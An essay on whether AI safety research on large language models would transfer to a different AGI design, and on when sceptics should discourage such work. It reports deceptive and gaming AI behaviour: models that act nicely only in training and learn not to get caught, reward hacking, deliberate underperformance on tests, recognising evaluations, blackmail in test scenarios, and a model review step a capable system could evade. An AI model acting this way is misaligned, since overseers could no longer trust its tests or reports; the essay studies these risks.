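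Byrnes tries to show how much of current models' ability comes from imitation, using rough numbers for a hard mathematical proof. A model with random weights might produce the right answer with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Learning to predict text could raise this to 0.1%, training on human feedback to 1%, and training on problems with checkable answers to 30%. Counted in powers of ten, text prediction accounts for about 95% of the improvement. Byrnes says the numbers are partly made up. They also give a different impression when judged by usefulness, because a user would hardly notice the improvement from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 0.1% but would certainly notice the one from 1% to 30%.

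Byrnes is uneasy about that last stage. Human feedback favours models that behave nicely, but it can't distinguish a nice model from one that behaves nicely during training and would turn on people if it got the chance. Training on checkable problems rewards success by any means, which he thinks makes bad behaviour more common. He expects that turning an LLM into AGI would take a lot more of this training and some form of continual learning, which would remove the reasons LLMs are fairly safe today. If he is right, today's reassuring results might not transfer even to future LLMs.

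Researchers disagree about whether *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), one of the field's most successful methods, would carry over to a different kind of system. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and the first model is trained to score well on those predictions. Greenblatt, replying to Byrnes, said that RLHF and interpretability could easily be applied to a system like MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games and video games through reinforcement learning and planning. He agreed that such systems might differ a lot from LLMs in other ways that matter for alignment, but he expected the two kinds of system to merge gradually, probably with an LLM as one component.

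Byrnes replies to this kind of argument in the essay. He says RLHF only nudges an LLM towards some of the behaviour it has already learned, and developers deliberately limit how far RLHF can move the model. A brain-like AGI would start with no such behaviour, so it would have to learn everything it does from its rewards. A powerful learner would then discover any difference between doing what people want and merely appearing to. He thinks the scoring model couldn't tell these apart, and that the AGI would learn not to get caught.

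Byrnes also expects an older problem to return, in which a system satisfies the letter of its reward function in a way nobody intended. One program avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game forever. LLMs usually understand what a request means, so people now joke about such worries, but a brain-like AGI would get its goals from the reward function as written, whatever its author meant. Byrnes is trying to work out what that code should be. He believes that the human brain's equivalent, which gives people compassion and respect for norms, would amount to dozens or hundreds of lines. He doesn't think he needs to experiment on a scheming AI to make progress, so better experiments on LLMs wouldn't help him much.

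If Byrnes is right about the design, research on good motives in LLMs would transfer poorly, but tests of dangerous abilities would transfer about as well as before. Greenblatt's answer is more convincing if the new system has an LLM inside it. In both cases the technique would probably run on the new system, but Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree about whether anyone should trust the result.

### LLMs that keep learning

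Seth Herd, who spent 23 years in a laboratory that modelled how the brain works, takes a position between the two. In a June 2026 summary of his research, he gives a 50% to 90% chance that the first AI capable of taking over will be an LLM with extra, more human-like abilities. He thinks something like Byrnes's brain-like AGI could still be developed first.

Herd wants to predict the design of the AI that matters in enough detail to see where its alignment is likely to fail. He expects developers to add lasting memory, so that models learn on the job, and to make them better at recognising when they are wrong and managing long plans. He objects to a split he sees in the field between researchers who study current models, as if the AI that matters will work in the same way, and those who study idealised agents, as if nobody could know anything about its design.

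Herd expects developers to align such a system with much the same methods they use now, but he expects the results to differ. A model might leave training with acceptable goals and then learn things that change how it understands them. He therefore studies whether alignment stays stable as a system learns. He has also proposed having a separate copy of the model review plans before the system acts on them or stores them in its memory, though he admits that a very intelligent model could probably get around this review.

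Predicting AGI designs is difficult, and Herd has made mistakes. In 2023 he expected that giving LLMs simple memory systems and planning prompts would soon make them useful agents. He now says he was largely wrong about the speed and order of these developments, although he thinks he identified the right additions. In another forum exchange, someone objected that many forecasts like this assume AGI will share a property of current AI, even when that property may change once AI gains the abilities it now lacks.

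Still, Herd's research is a good choice for someone who doesn't know which scenario to expect. Byrnes also thinks continual learning would make AGI harder to align, because an AI that kept changing its own weights would gradually become a different AI. Experiments on how a model's goals change as it learns would therefore address a danger they both expect, even if the details differed.

The boundary between the scenarios may also be vague. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post expected a period of hybrid systems and pointed out that developers can add new kinds of layers to a transformer and later phase out some of the old ones. It might then be unclear whether the system was still a transformer. A gradual change would give researchers more chances to adapt their methods than the sudden one that Byrnes expects.

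### Two bets from 2016

The field has already been through one large change. In 2016 the most impressive AI systems were agents that had learned to play games, and hardly anyone in AI safety was working on language models. Two pieces of research from that year were meant to prepare for AGI built with the machine learning of the time.

Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI soon afterwards, published an essay called *Prosaic AI alignment* in November 2016. By "prosaic" AGI he meant AGI built without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence, for example by training much larger neural networks with known methods. He argued that prosaic AGI was plausible enough to prepare for, though he didn't claim it would happen. He also argued that people couldn't put off preparing on the grounds that nobody knew what AGI would look like, because if it turned out to be prosaic, they already knew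 roughly what it would look like.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had published *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Jessica Taylor and three colleagues, that July. MIRI mainly worked on the mathematical theory of idealised agents, and the new agenda was a hedge in case advanced AI resembled the machine learning systems of the day. It listed eight problems, including how to make a system imitate people reliably, limit its side effects, and pursue a goal without taking it to extremes.

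Christiano's approach became mainstream, and people now often call research on existing kinds of AI "prosaic alignment." The researchers who had led MIRI's agenda had left or gone on leave by the end of 2017, and MIRI put little further work into it.

Some of MIRI's problems turned out to matter for LLMs, which learn mainly by imitating people. Developers also limit how far RLHF can change a model, which is one way to avoid pushing a goal to extremes. But they arrived at both the problems and this method independently of MIRI's agenda. The agenda correctly identified some of the problems but contributed little to the solutions, because hardly anyone stayed to work on them. An institute that hedges against its own main view may find it hard to sustain that work. A sceptic who hopes that colleagues will prepare for the scaling scenario should probably want some of them to believe in it.

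### From simulated robots to chatbots

The method behind RLHF went through that paradigm shift. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train agents to do things that people could recognise but couldn't easily define in code. A person watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices, and the agent trained to get a high score from it.

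If *R*(A) is the total reward that the model predicts for clip A, then the predicted probability that a person will prefer A to B is

*e*^*R*(A) / (*e*^*R*(A) + *e*^*R*(B)).

Two clips with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a 1-point difference raises the higher-scoring clip's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the choices people made.

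Agents trained with 700 comparisons by people did nearly as well on a set of simulated robot tasks as agents trained on the true reward. The researchers used 5,500 comparisons for Atari video games, with more mixed results. They also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which nobody had written a reward function, using 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of a person's time.

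OpenAI tried the method on a language model, a version of GPT-2, in 2019. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to change the style in which the model continued a text. Summarising was harder, and after 60,000 comparisons the model mostly copied whole sentences from the article.

Three years later, OpenAI used the method to train InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. It hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for the model to imitate, then ranked four to nine of its answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The reward model used the same formula as in 2017, with A and B now standing for two answers instead of two clips. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion weights, people preferred InstructGPT's answers about 85% of the time.

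So a method that researchers had developed on robots and games became a standard way to train LLMs to behave well. Christiano and his colleagues didn't have to foresee chatbots for it to transfer, because it only required the system to produce something people could compare and to learn from a score.

One success doesn't show how often safety research transfers to a new kind of system. People remember RLHF because it worked, but much of the safety research from 2016 and 2017 had no obvious influence on today's models. The transfer also took about five years and much extra work, including the written examples and the limit on how far training could move the model. If the next change is as fast as Byrnes expects, researchers won't have five years to adapt earlier work.

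It is also unclear how large the change was. *Foom & Doom 2* notes Christiano's 2023 claim that AI had gone more than ten years with essentially no paradigm change that mattered for alignment. Game-playing agents and LLMs are both neural networks, and developers train them in broadly similar ways. On that view, the history of RLHF is little evidence about what would happen if somebody discovered a really new algorithm. Byrnes finds the view baffling because he considers MuZero and LLMs wildly different for alignment. But if game-playing agents and LLMs are that different, it is more impressive that RLHF carried over from one to the other.

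He could answer that the method moved in the easy direction, from agents that learned everything from rewards to models that had already learned from people. He expects the next change to go back the other way. The early experiments give him some support. OpenAI reported in 2017 that a simulated robot meant to grasp an object had learned to place its hand between the object and the camera instead, because the people comparing the clips rewarded what looked like a grasp.

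## Can preparing for the scaling scenario do harm?

If LLMs never become dangerous, preparing for them might be wasted effort. It might also make other dangers worse, and for a sceptic even a small harm of that kind could outweigh a large benefit. Suppose again that a sceptic gives the scaling scenario a 10% chance and the new-paradigm scenario 90%, with equal stakes, and that a project would lower the chance of disaster in the scaling scenario by one percentage point. The project would do more harm than good if it also raised the chance of disaster in the new-paradigm scenario by more than a ninth of a point, because that scenario is nine times as likely.

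The risk of doing harm gives a sceptic a stronger reason to discourage colleagues than the risk of wasted effort does. A researcher who spends a career on the wrong scenario mostly loses the good they could have done elsewhere, while making the more likely disaster worse endangers everybody.

### Making models more capable

Work that makes a model safer can also make it more useful. RLHF, for example, began as safety research and later helped make ChatGPT a product that millions of people wanted.

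In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined a related problem, that progress in general ability can pass for progress in safety. They took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ability tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and calculated the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, so they used it as their measure of general ability.

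Next they ranked the models by general ability and by their scores on each safety benchmark, with higher scores meaning safer. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. The ability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, and the researchers counted any correlation under 40% as low.

| What a high score indicates | Benchmark | Correlation with general ability |
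|---|---|---|
| Knowing everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people would prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating groups alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting tricks that people use to get harmful answers | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

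Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general ability. A company could therefore train a larger model, change nothing about its safety methods and still report better safety scores. Ren and colleagues give the example of a bias benchmark whose creators included some plain reading-comprehension questions for comparison. Scores on these questions had a 76.8% correlation with general ability, but developers, including Google DeepMind, reported them as a measure of safety.

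The choice of formula can greatly change how strongly a measure correlates with accuracy. The Brier score, one measure of whether a model's confidence reflects how reliable its answers are, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy. It adds the gap between the model's confidence and its actual success rate to a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. When the researchers measured only the gap, the correlation fell to 20.1%.

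These correlations show that more capable models get higher scores on many safety tests. That would happen even if nobody did safety research, so the correlations don't show that safety research made models more capable. Ren and colleagues recommend that researchers report how closely scores on a new safety benchmark correlate with ability, and work on problems that will remain when models get larger. A sceptic could give this advice on choosing projects without opposing preparation.

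More recent evidence is mixed. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and decides which are unsafe. The benchmark's main score correlated at 0.76 with a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly judged safe correlated at only 0.16. That second correlation was 0.85 when only nine models had been tested, so correlations from a small group of models can be very unreliable.

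More capable models also behaved worse in fictional scenarios that tempted them to blackmail someone or leak information, with a correlation of −0.44. Greater ability therefore doesn't always improve behaviour. Work aimed at behaviour can have a separate effect. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that safety training made agents much less vulnerable than greater general ability alone would predict.

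RLHF remains the best example of real spillover, but scaling sceptics have less reason than most to mind it. If LLMs can't become AGI, making them more useful doesn't bring AGI much closer. It could still make LLMs more dangerous in other ways, or attract money and chips that a later kind of AI could use. Safety researchers can also end up doing capabilities work. In 2023 a reader of Byrnes's "plateau-ist" post complained that people who came to AI because of safety often ended up making models more capable, and called this an occupational hazard.

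### False assurance

DeepMind's strategy lets staff argue that a model needs no special safeguards because it scored low on tests of dangerous abilities. If the model did badly on purpose, the company might release it with more confidence than if nobody had tested it. The same could happen if a model behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than 100 experts, finds that testing models before release has become harder since the first edition in January 2025. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

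In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of conversations and other tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed each model the records and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether the purpose was to get something done or to measure the model's performance. A record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

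A model that guessed would give a test record a higher score than a real one about half the time. The 12 models did so 76% to 89% of the time, counting ties as half. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the three large companies in the study, each did better than the same company's older models.

Models sometimes mention being tested unprompted. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Apollo Research that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs on some scheming tests. Anthropic reported that a later model, Sonnet 4.5, mentioned it in 20% of cases early in training and 80% by the end. A model can also distinguish tests from real use without saying so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier given only a model's internal activity could tell test prompts from real ones in all six models, though far from perfectly.

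None of this shows how often models behave differently because they recognise a test. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, and leave open whether models act on this knowledge when nobody asks. Other researchers altered the internal signals linked to recognising tests and found that safety-related behaviour changed, so recognition and behaviour are at least sometimes connected. A model that recognises a test may also behave worse than it would in real use, because it realises that nothing real is at stake.

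A test can mislead even if the model hides nothing. On R-Judge, a model that always answered "unsafe" would get a higher main score than five of the 21 models with valid results, without judging anything. AgentHarm, another benchmark that Wang and colleagues used, rates an agent as safer the less of a harmful task it completes. Of the 18 models they compared, the one that scored as the safest was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that did poorly on hard science questions. Its score may partly reflect an inability to do the tasks, in which case a more capable successor could look much less safe without having worse motives.

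Tests can give false assurance, which is a good reason to distrust a pass, but a failure can still be very informative. When OpenAI found that Astra could attack well-protected systems, it had a reason to strengthen its safeguards whether or not Astra recognised the test. Li and colleagues propose that developers publish, alongside each result, how easily models recognise the test. Researchers discovered the problem by doing this kind of work. If sceptics had talked them out of it, companies would probably still have tested their models, but with fewer outsiders pointing out flaws in the tests.

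Byrnes has another reason to worry about false assurance. Detailed plans for LLMs could make governments feel ready for AGI in general, even though the plans assume that AGI needs an enormous data centre. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card might be enough. A reader of his 2025 essay concluded that, if so, attempts to govern AI were hopeless and people would have to solve alignment before anyone invented AGI. If Byrnes is right, rules that apply only to very large training runs would make people feel protected but do little to protect them. This objection applies to rules and plans made by people who forget what they assumed about AGI. It hardly applies to research on how LLMs deceive people.

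### Crying wolf

If researchers warn about LLMs for years and nothing terrible happens, people may not listen to their warnings about the next kind of AI. This should worry Byrnes more than most, because he thinks the next kind is the dangerous one.

Soon after the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a pause in training the largest models, a reader commented on Byrnes's 2023 post that fear of crying wolf was a dangerous way to think about coordinating on AI safety. Byrnes replied that it was "incredibly stupid" to blame people for over-preparing if the preparation had made sense given what they knew at the time. But people do blame them, and he thought planners should take this into account until somebody found a way to change it.

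The reader answered that the damage would depend on what the pause produced. Alignment researchers weren't afraid that GPT-4 would take over the world, so nobody could fairly mock them when it didn't. A pause that produced no interesting research would look bad, but the reader expected plenty of results, especially from interpretability, where much was still unexplored. The reader also wanted the organisers to announce in advance what the pause was for and what would count as success.

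Health authorities faced such blame after the 2009 flu pandemic. The World Health Organization declared the pandemic that June, and governments ordered large amounts of vaccine, but the disease turned out milder than many had feared. In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe criticised the WHO and other health authorities for wasting public money and frightening people unnecessarily. It's harder to show that anyone ignored a later warning because of this episode.

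Successful preparation can attract the same complaint. Before 2000, programmers spent years repairing software that stored each year as two digits. Few serious failures followed, and people still disagree about how many the repairs prevented. If LLMs never cause a catastrophe, safety researchers may not be able to show whether their work was the reason.

But the Hugging Face breach and the finding about Astra already make it hard to say that people who prepared for dangerous LLMs were worrying about nothing. They risk more credibility by predicting that LLMs will become AGI, because that prediction could be wrong even if LLMs do a lot of damage.

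Many people are very confident that AI will kill everyone but only moderately confident that this AI will be an LLM. In 2023, Byrnes asked them to make that clearer, so that a failure of LLMs to become AGI would do much less to discredit their other warnings. This precaution takes little effort and matters mainly for public statements, since hardly anyone outside the field would notice if an interpretability project turned out to have been unnecessary.

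### Pushing researchers towards new algorithms

Byrnes opposed the 2023 pause because he thought it could help in one scenario and do harm in the other. If LLMs are going to become AGI, pausing the training of models larger than any before would delay it. If AGI needs a different algorithm, a limit on size would do little to delay it, because once somebody finds that algorithm, a model of GPT-4's size or much smaller could be large enough. The pause could even bring AGI sooner, because he thinks scaling competes with the search for better algorithms, so less scaling would mean more of that search.

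For a sceptic, this is the most direct way that preparation could backfire, because by working as intended it would increase the danger in the scenario the sceptic considers most likely.

Readers raised two objections. One was that LLMs help people write code, share ideas and do research, so a pause would also slow the search for algorithms. Byrnes agreed that this was one consideration among many, but he still expected, without much confidence, that a pause would speed up algorithmic progress on balance. He saw LLM assistants as similar to the programming tools researchers already had. That view was more plausible in 2023, before a model had written hundreds of mathematical manuscripts.

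The other objection was that a great many researchers were already looking for new algorithms, including many who had never believed in scaling. Byrnes answered that ideas don't turn up as soon as people look for them. His example was belief propagation, a method of reasoning with probabilities that was published in 1982, though he saw no reason it couldn't have been published in 1962. Researchers had also tried for decades, without much success, to make AI plan flexibly at several levels of detail.

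That answer weakens his case against the pause. If decades of searching haven't produced the missing ideas, adding the researchers freed up by a pause might not produce them much sooner. Nobody has measured how a pause affects the search, and OpenAI's two-week pause in 2026 was too short to show any effect.

The argument applies only to measures that limit scaling. Testing a model or studying how it works doesn't stop anyone from training a larger one. Byrnes himself proposed that researchers stop publishing ideas that might lead to AGI, and that their managers stop basing promotions on publications. He pointed out that researchers in most other industries publish far less. He doubted that these changes would gain much time, but they could help in either scenario.

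### Drawing attention from other problems

Doctorow called worrying about intelligent AI a distraction. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more detailed case in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They classify catastrophic misalignment as a *speculative* risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research might settle the question. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and later measurements settled the question.

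Their main reason for doubt is that organisations don't trust a new system with important decisions until it has done well at less important ones. If someone asked a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, people would switch it off and redesign it. These sceptics accept that a system might deceive its testers, but they see this as an engineering problem and expect better AI to also help people detect it.

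The Hugging Face breach doesn't fit this picture very well, because it happened during a test, before anyone had decided to trust the agents with anything important. But people found out and stopped the agents, and nothing close to a catastrophe followed, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

If critics of this planning are right about AI, the greatest dangers come from people who use it to pursue their own interests. They list job losses, inequality, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and the concentration of power, among others. Every hour a politician spends on runaway AI would then be an hour not spent on these problems.

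Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a conflict that more time and attention wouldn't remove. *Nonproliferation* policies limit who can obtain powerful AI, for instance by requiring licences or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Such policies might help contain a superintelligence, but they concentrate power. Making powerful models widely available helps more people defend themselves, but it would make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a compromise would work, and they reject nonproliferation.

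They want governments to aim for *resilience*, which means acting before anything goes wrong to limit the damage when it does. They sort the policies into four groups and say that three of them would help whatever AI turns out to be. One of these protects democratic foundations such as the free press, another builds expertise and funds research on AI risks, and the third includes early-warning systems, defences against known dangers and protection for whistleblowers. The remaining group, which includes releasing open models, could backfire if superintelligence arrived, so they recommend it more cautiously.

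Much of the preparation for dangerous LLMs falls into categories that Narayanan and Kapoor support. Tests for dangerous abilities provide early warning, and interpretability research could help people detect deception. Narayanan and Kapoor would like more of the money to go to neglected questions, such as how criminals actually use AI, but they don't ask anyone to stop preparing. They object mainly to nonproliferation.

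People who reject the view that AI is a normal technology can still accept many of the policies proposed by those who hold it. In *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a writer who posts as oliviahelens argues that a technology can have gradual effects at first and still be unlike anything before it. But she thinks those policies may be right, for nearly the opposite reason. She considers it especially important that defences keep up with attacks because AI is not normal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which focuses on the most capable models, also gives resilience an important role, because other safeguards will probably fail to prevent some incidents.

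Narayanan and Kapoor answer a critic in a 2026 follow-up, the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. The critic agreed that AI's economic effects looked fairly normal so far, but thought that its risks in hacking and biology justified extraordinary measures, including restrictions on what companies can release. Narayanan and Kapoor set out the drawbacks of such measures and propose ways to become more resilient without them. In a passage that the Berkman Klein Center quotes, they add that getting better at policy would help with future technologies too. If so, that policy work would also be useful for a new paradigm.

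Present harms and the scaling scenario may not always have to compete for attention. A legal review on Jotwell notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes and misinformation. Governments can pass those laws whatever they think about AGI. Hacking is both a present harm and one of the main dangers in the scaling scenario, so work to prevent it addresses both concerns.

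### Which work the objections count against

Several of the objections apply only to certain projects. Spillover is a reason to be careful with methods like RLHF, which make a model more attractive to customers, but not with tests of whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Byrnes's argument about algorithms concerns pauses and other limits on scaling. Narayanan and Kapoor object to nonproliferation, and more generally to what they call extraordinary intervention. As the education writer Stephen Downes reports their view, such measures tend to act on anticipated harm, restrict people who aren't responsible for it and bypass normal government process. Research on how models deceive people also prepares for a harm that may not happen, but it doesn't restrict those people or bypass that process.

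Other objections are to how people present the work. A researcher can avoid much of the risk to credibility by saying "if LLMs become AGI" instead of "when", and a company can avoid some false assurance by not treating a passed test as proof of safety. Governments can also prepare without committing to a forecast. *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that governments avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building the ability to regulate it competently later.

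Only two objections seem to apply to all of this planning. It takes up attention, and any visible preparation can make people complacent. Both also apply to preparing for brain-like AGI, or for almost anything else. To argue against all such planning on these grounds, a sceptic would have to show that these harms outweigh its benefits, including whatever would transfer to a new paradigm. Nobody has good estimates of the harms or the benefits.

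## When is discouraging work different from disagreeing with it?

A sceptic who leaves LLM safety for other research risks only their own career on their judgement, but if they also persuade ten colleagues to leave and turn out to be wrong, eleven people will have made the same mistake. The sceptic also can't control where the ten go. Some might work on new paradigms, but others might leave AI safety or take jobs making models more capable.

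Discouraging other people's work therefore needs a stronger justification than choosing your own project. Disagreement doesn't carry the same risk, because colleagues can consider an argument that LLMs will fall short and keep working.

### Dividing a field between approaches

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or guess and build models from toy parts. Everyone agrees that X-rays give a single chemist the better chance, so everyone uses X-rays. But only model-building could have solved the problem, so it remains unsolved.

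In a simple version of his model, each method has a maximum chance of success, *p*₁ or *p*₂, which it would approach if the number of workers were unlimited. With *n* workers, the chance is the maximum multiplied by (1 − *e*^(−*kn*)), where *k* measures how quickly the method responds to extra workers. If there are *N* workers altogether and the first method is more promising, the community does best when the number using it is

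*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*.

The other workers should use the less promising method. If the formula gives more than *N*, nobody should.

Suppose a sceptic gives the new-paradigm scenario a 90% chance and the scaling scenario 10%, and thinks unlimited work on either would have a 50% chance of preventing disaster if that scenario happened. Work on the new-paradigm scenario then has at most a 45% chance of preventing disaster, and work on the scaling scenario at most 5%. Suppose also that the field has 100 researchers and that *k* is 0.05, so 14 researchers working on an approach achieve about half of its maximum chance.

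| Researchers on the new paradigm | Researchers on scaling | Chance that the scenario happens and the preparation for it works |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 44.7% |
| 72 | 28 | 47.5% |
| 5 | 95 | 14.9% |

By these numbers, the sceptic should badly want some of the 95 researchers to move, but should want 28 to stay. Keeping them there sacrifices little and protects against the sceptic being wrong. If the odds were really reversed, a field with nobody working on scaling would have only a 5% chance of success, while a field with 28 people working on it would have a 39% chance.

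To simplify the algebra, Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed. This fits the two scenarios fairly well if only one of them comes first. The example leaves out transfer, and its result depends heavily on *k*. If an approach needed 32 or more researchers to achieve half of what it can offer, the best plan would put all 100 on the likelier scenario. So the model doesn't imply that every unlikely idea deserves some researchers.

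Kitcher also distinguishes believing a theory from pursuing it. Someone who sees themselves as part of a community might work on an idea they consider inferior because somebody should. But in practice, minority approaches often depend on believers. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces, but the geologist Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing the theory of continental drift. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for this. MIRI's attempt to hedge against its own main view went less well, since hardly anyone stayed to do the work.

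Ambition can help too, because a scientist who wants a prize may choose the less promising method to face fewer competitors. In the example above, ambition wouldn't be enough, because a lone researcher on scaling would have a 0.24% chance of the prize, compared with 0.45% as one of a hundred working on the new paradigm.

In Kitcher's model, scientists already agree on how promising each method is. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon have criticised this model. In *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg instead treats research approaches as points on a landscape that scientists must explore to learn each one's value. *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, a review of several such models, traces many of the benefits of dividing up research to differences between the scientists. AI safety researchers already have such differences, since they disagree about how likely each scenario is.

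### How far should a sceptic move towards colleagues?

Philosophers call two people *epistemic peers* if they are equally likely to be right about a question. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) argues that people should give a peer's conclusions the same weight as their own, which he calls the *equal weight view*. Otherwise, he says, someone could conclude that they were the better judge just by noting their disagreements and assuming that the peer had made most of the mistakes.

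Suppose a sceptic gives the scaling scenario a 5% chance and a peer gives it 65%. The simplest way to give both views equal weight is to average them, which gives 35%. Even if the sceptic gave the peer's view only a tenth of the weight, the result would be 11%, which would more than double the sceptic's estimate of the expected benefit of preparing.

*Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* quotes Elga's exact rule, which is more careful than averaging. Under this rule, people weigh each other's judgements by how much they would have trusted each other before thinking the question through or hearing each other's answers, given what they now know about how each judgement came about. A sceptic could count a colleague's long experience with LLMs or poor forecasting record, but couldn't dismiss the colleague just for reaching an answer the sceptic thinks is wrong.

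Byrnes has described changing his mind in roughly this way. In April 2023 he said the models' achievements since GPT-2 had impressed him less than some of his friends' reactions. These friends were reasonable people who had spent much more time with LLMs than he had, and they thought GPT was rapidly approaching the singularity.

The number of people who disagree is weak evidence of who is right, because which view has the majority depends on whom one counts. Byrnes is in a small minority in AI safety, but most of those who answered the AAAI survey's question on AGI shared his doubt. Safety researchers also read many of the same essays, so their judgements aren't fully independent. And people who expect AGI from LLMs have as much reason to move towards well-informed sceptics as the sceptics have to move towards them.

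If both sides moved towards the middle, both would probably think each scenario deserved preparation. But if everyone in the field held the same view, they might all choose the same project, as Kitcher's chemists did, so they would have to divide the work on purpose.

### Can one sceptic decide for everyone?

In 1859 a landowner, Thomas Austin, had a dozen or two rabbits sent from England to Australia, where their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have introduced rabbits, but it took only one who thought it was a good idea. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this example to show what can go wrong when any member of a group can act for everybody. The member who most overestimates the benefits acts, so the group acts too often, even if all its members mean well.

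In a model of the unilateralist's curse, each person's estimate is the true value of the action plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, one person has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action worthwhile. If five people decide separately, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − 0.16)⁵, or 58%. Auctions have a similar problem, as Armstrong points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). The winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

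Someone who writes a blog post against LLM safety work isn't deciding for everyone, because readers can ignore it. But Bostrom and colleagues also discuss cases where any member of a group can *spoil* a plan, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto, so the most pessimistic member decides. Discouragement is more like a veto when it comes from a supervisor whose permission a student needs, or from a funder that pays for most of a field. A famous researcher falls in between, because nobody has to follow their advice but many newcomers might.

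Bostrom and colleagues propose correcting the bias with a *principle of conformity*, under which people become less willing to act alone. They can share their reasoning, hold a vote, or act only when the benefits look large. In one example, two people should each require an estimated value of at least 0.54 before acting, and four people should each require at least 1. People can also defer to the group in what they do without changing what they believe, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Byrnes does something similar when he says that LLMs will fall short but doesn't try to stop other people from preparing.

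*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* objects that people often treat the curse as a problem for any group whose members can act alone. People who know about the bias can allow for it, as the thresholds do. Bostrom and colleagues also concede that history may not support conformity, because important progress often came from people whose contemporaries opposed them. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably wouldn't have. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises this concession. The concession is a good reason to let sceptics argue against a majority, but a weaker reason to let one sceptic decide what everyone else works on.

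The curse can also be a reason *for* discouragement. If five funders separately consider a harmful project, and their judgements vary as in the example, there is a 58% chance that at least one pays for it. A funder that turns the project down could help by telling the others why, and they would still be free to disagree.

### Reasons that stay private

Sharing reasons can be dangerous. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could cause a chain reaction and an enormous explosion, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues say this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later decided he had overestimated the German threat.

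Byrnes faces a similar choice about whether to share his private reasons for doubting LLMs, since sharing them could bring AGI sooner if they are right. Two commenters on his 2023 post also preferred not to detail in public what they thought LLMs lacked. Nobody else can tell whether all three have the same reason or contradictory ones.

Byrnes's colleagues should still give his doubt some weight, because he has thought about the question for years and has published some of his other arguments. Suppose a colleague gives the scaling scenario a 65% chance, and thinks someone like Byrnes is twice as likely to report private reasons for doubt if LLMs will fall short than if they won't. The colleague should then lower that 65% to about 48%. If the colleague could read the reasons and found that they favoured the sceptics by ten to one, the 65% would instead fall to about 16%. These numbers are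 invented, but they show how much less persuasive an argument can be when it is kept private.

There are good reasons to give Byrnes's private arguments only modest weight. Outsiders can't tell whether a secret argument is decisive or mistaken. When Byrnes published his argument about continual learning, readers quickly suggested ways around it, but hardly anyone has had the chance to do that with his private arguments. He has also described his record in forecasting AI as "basically nonexistent".

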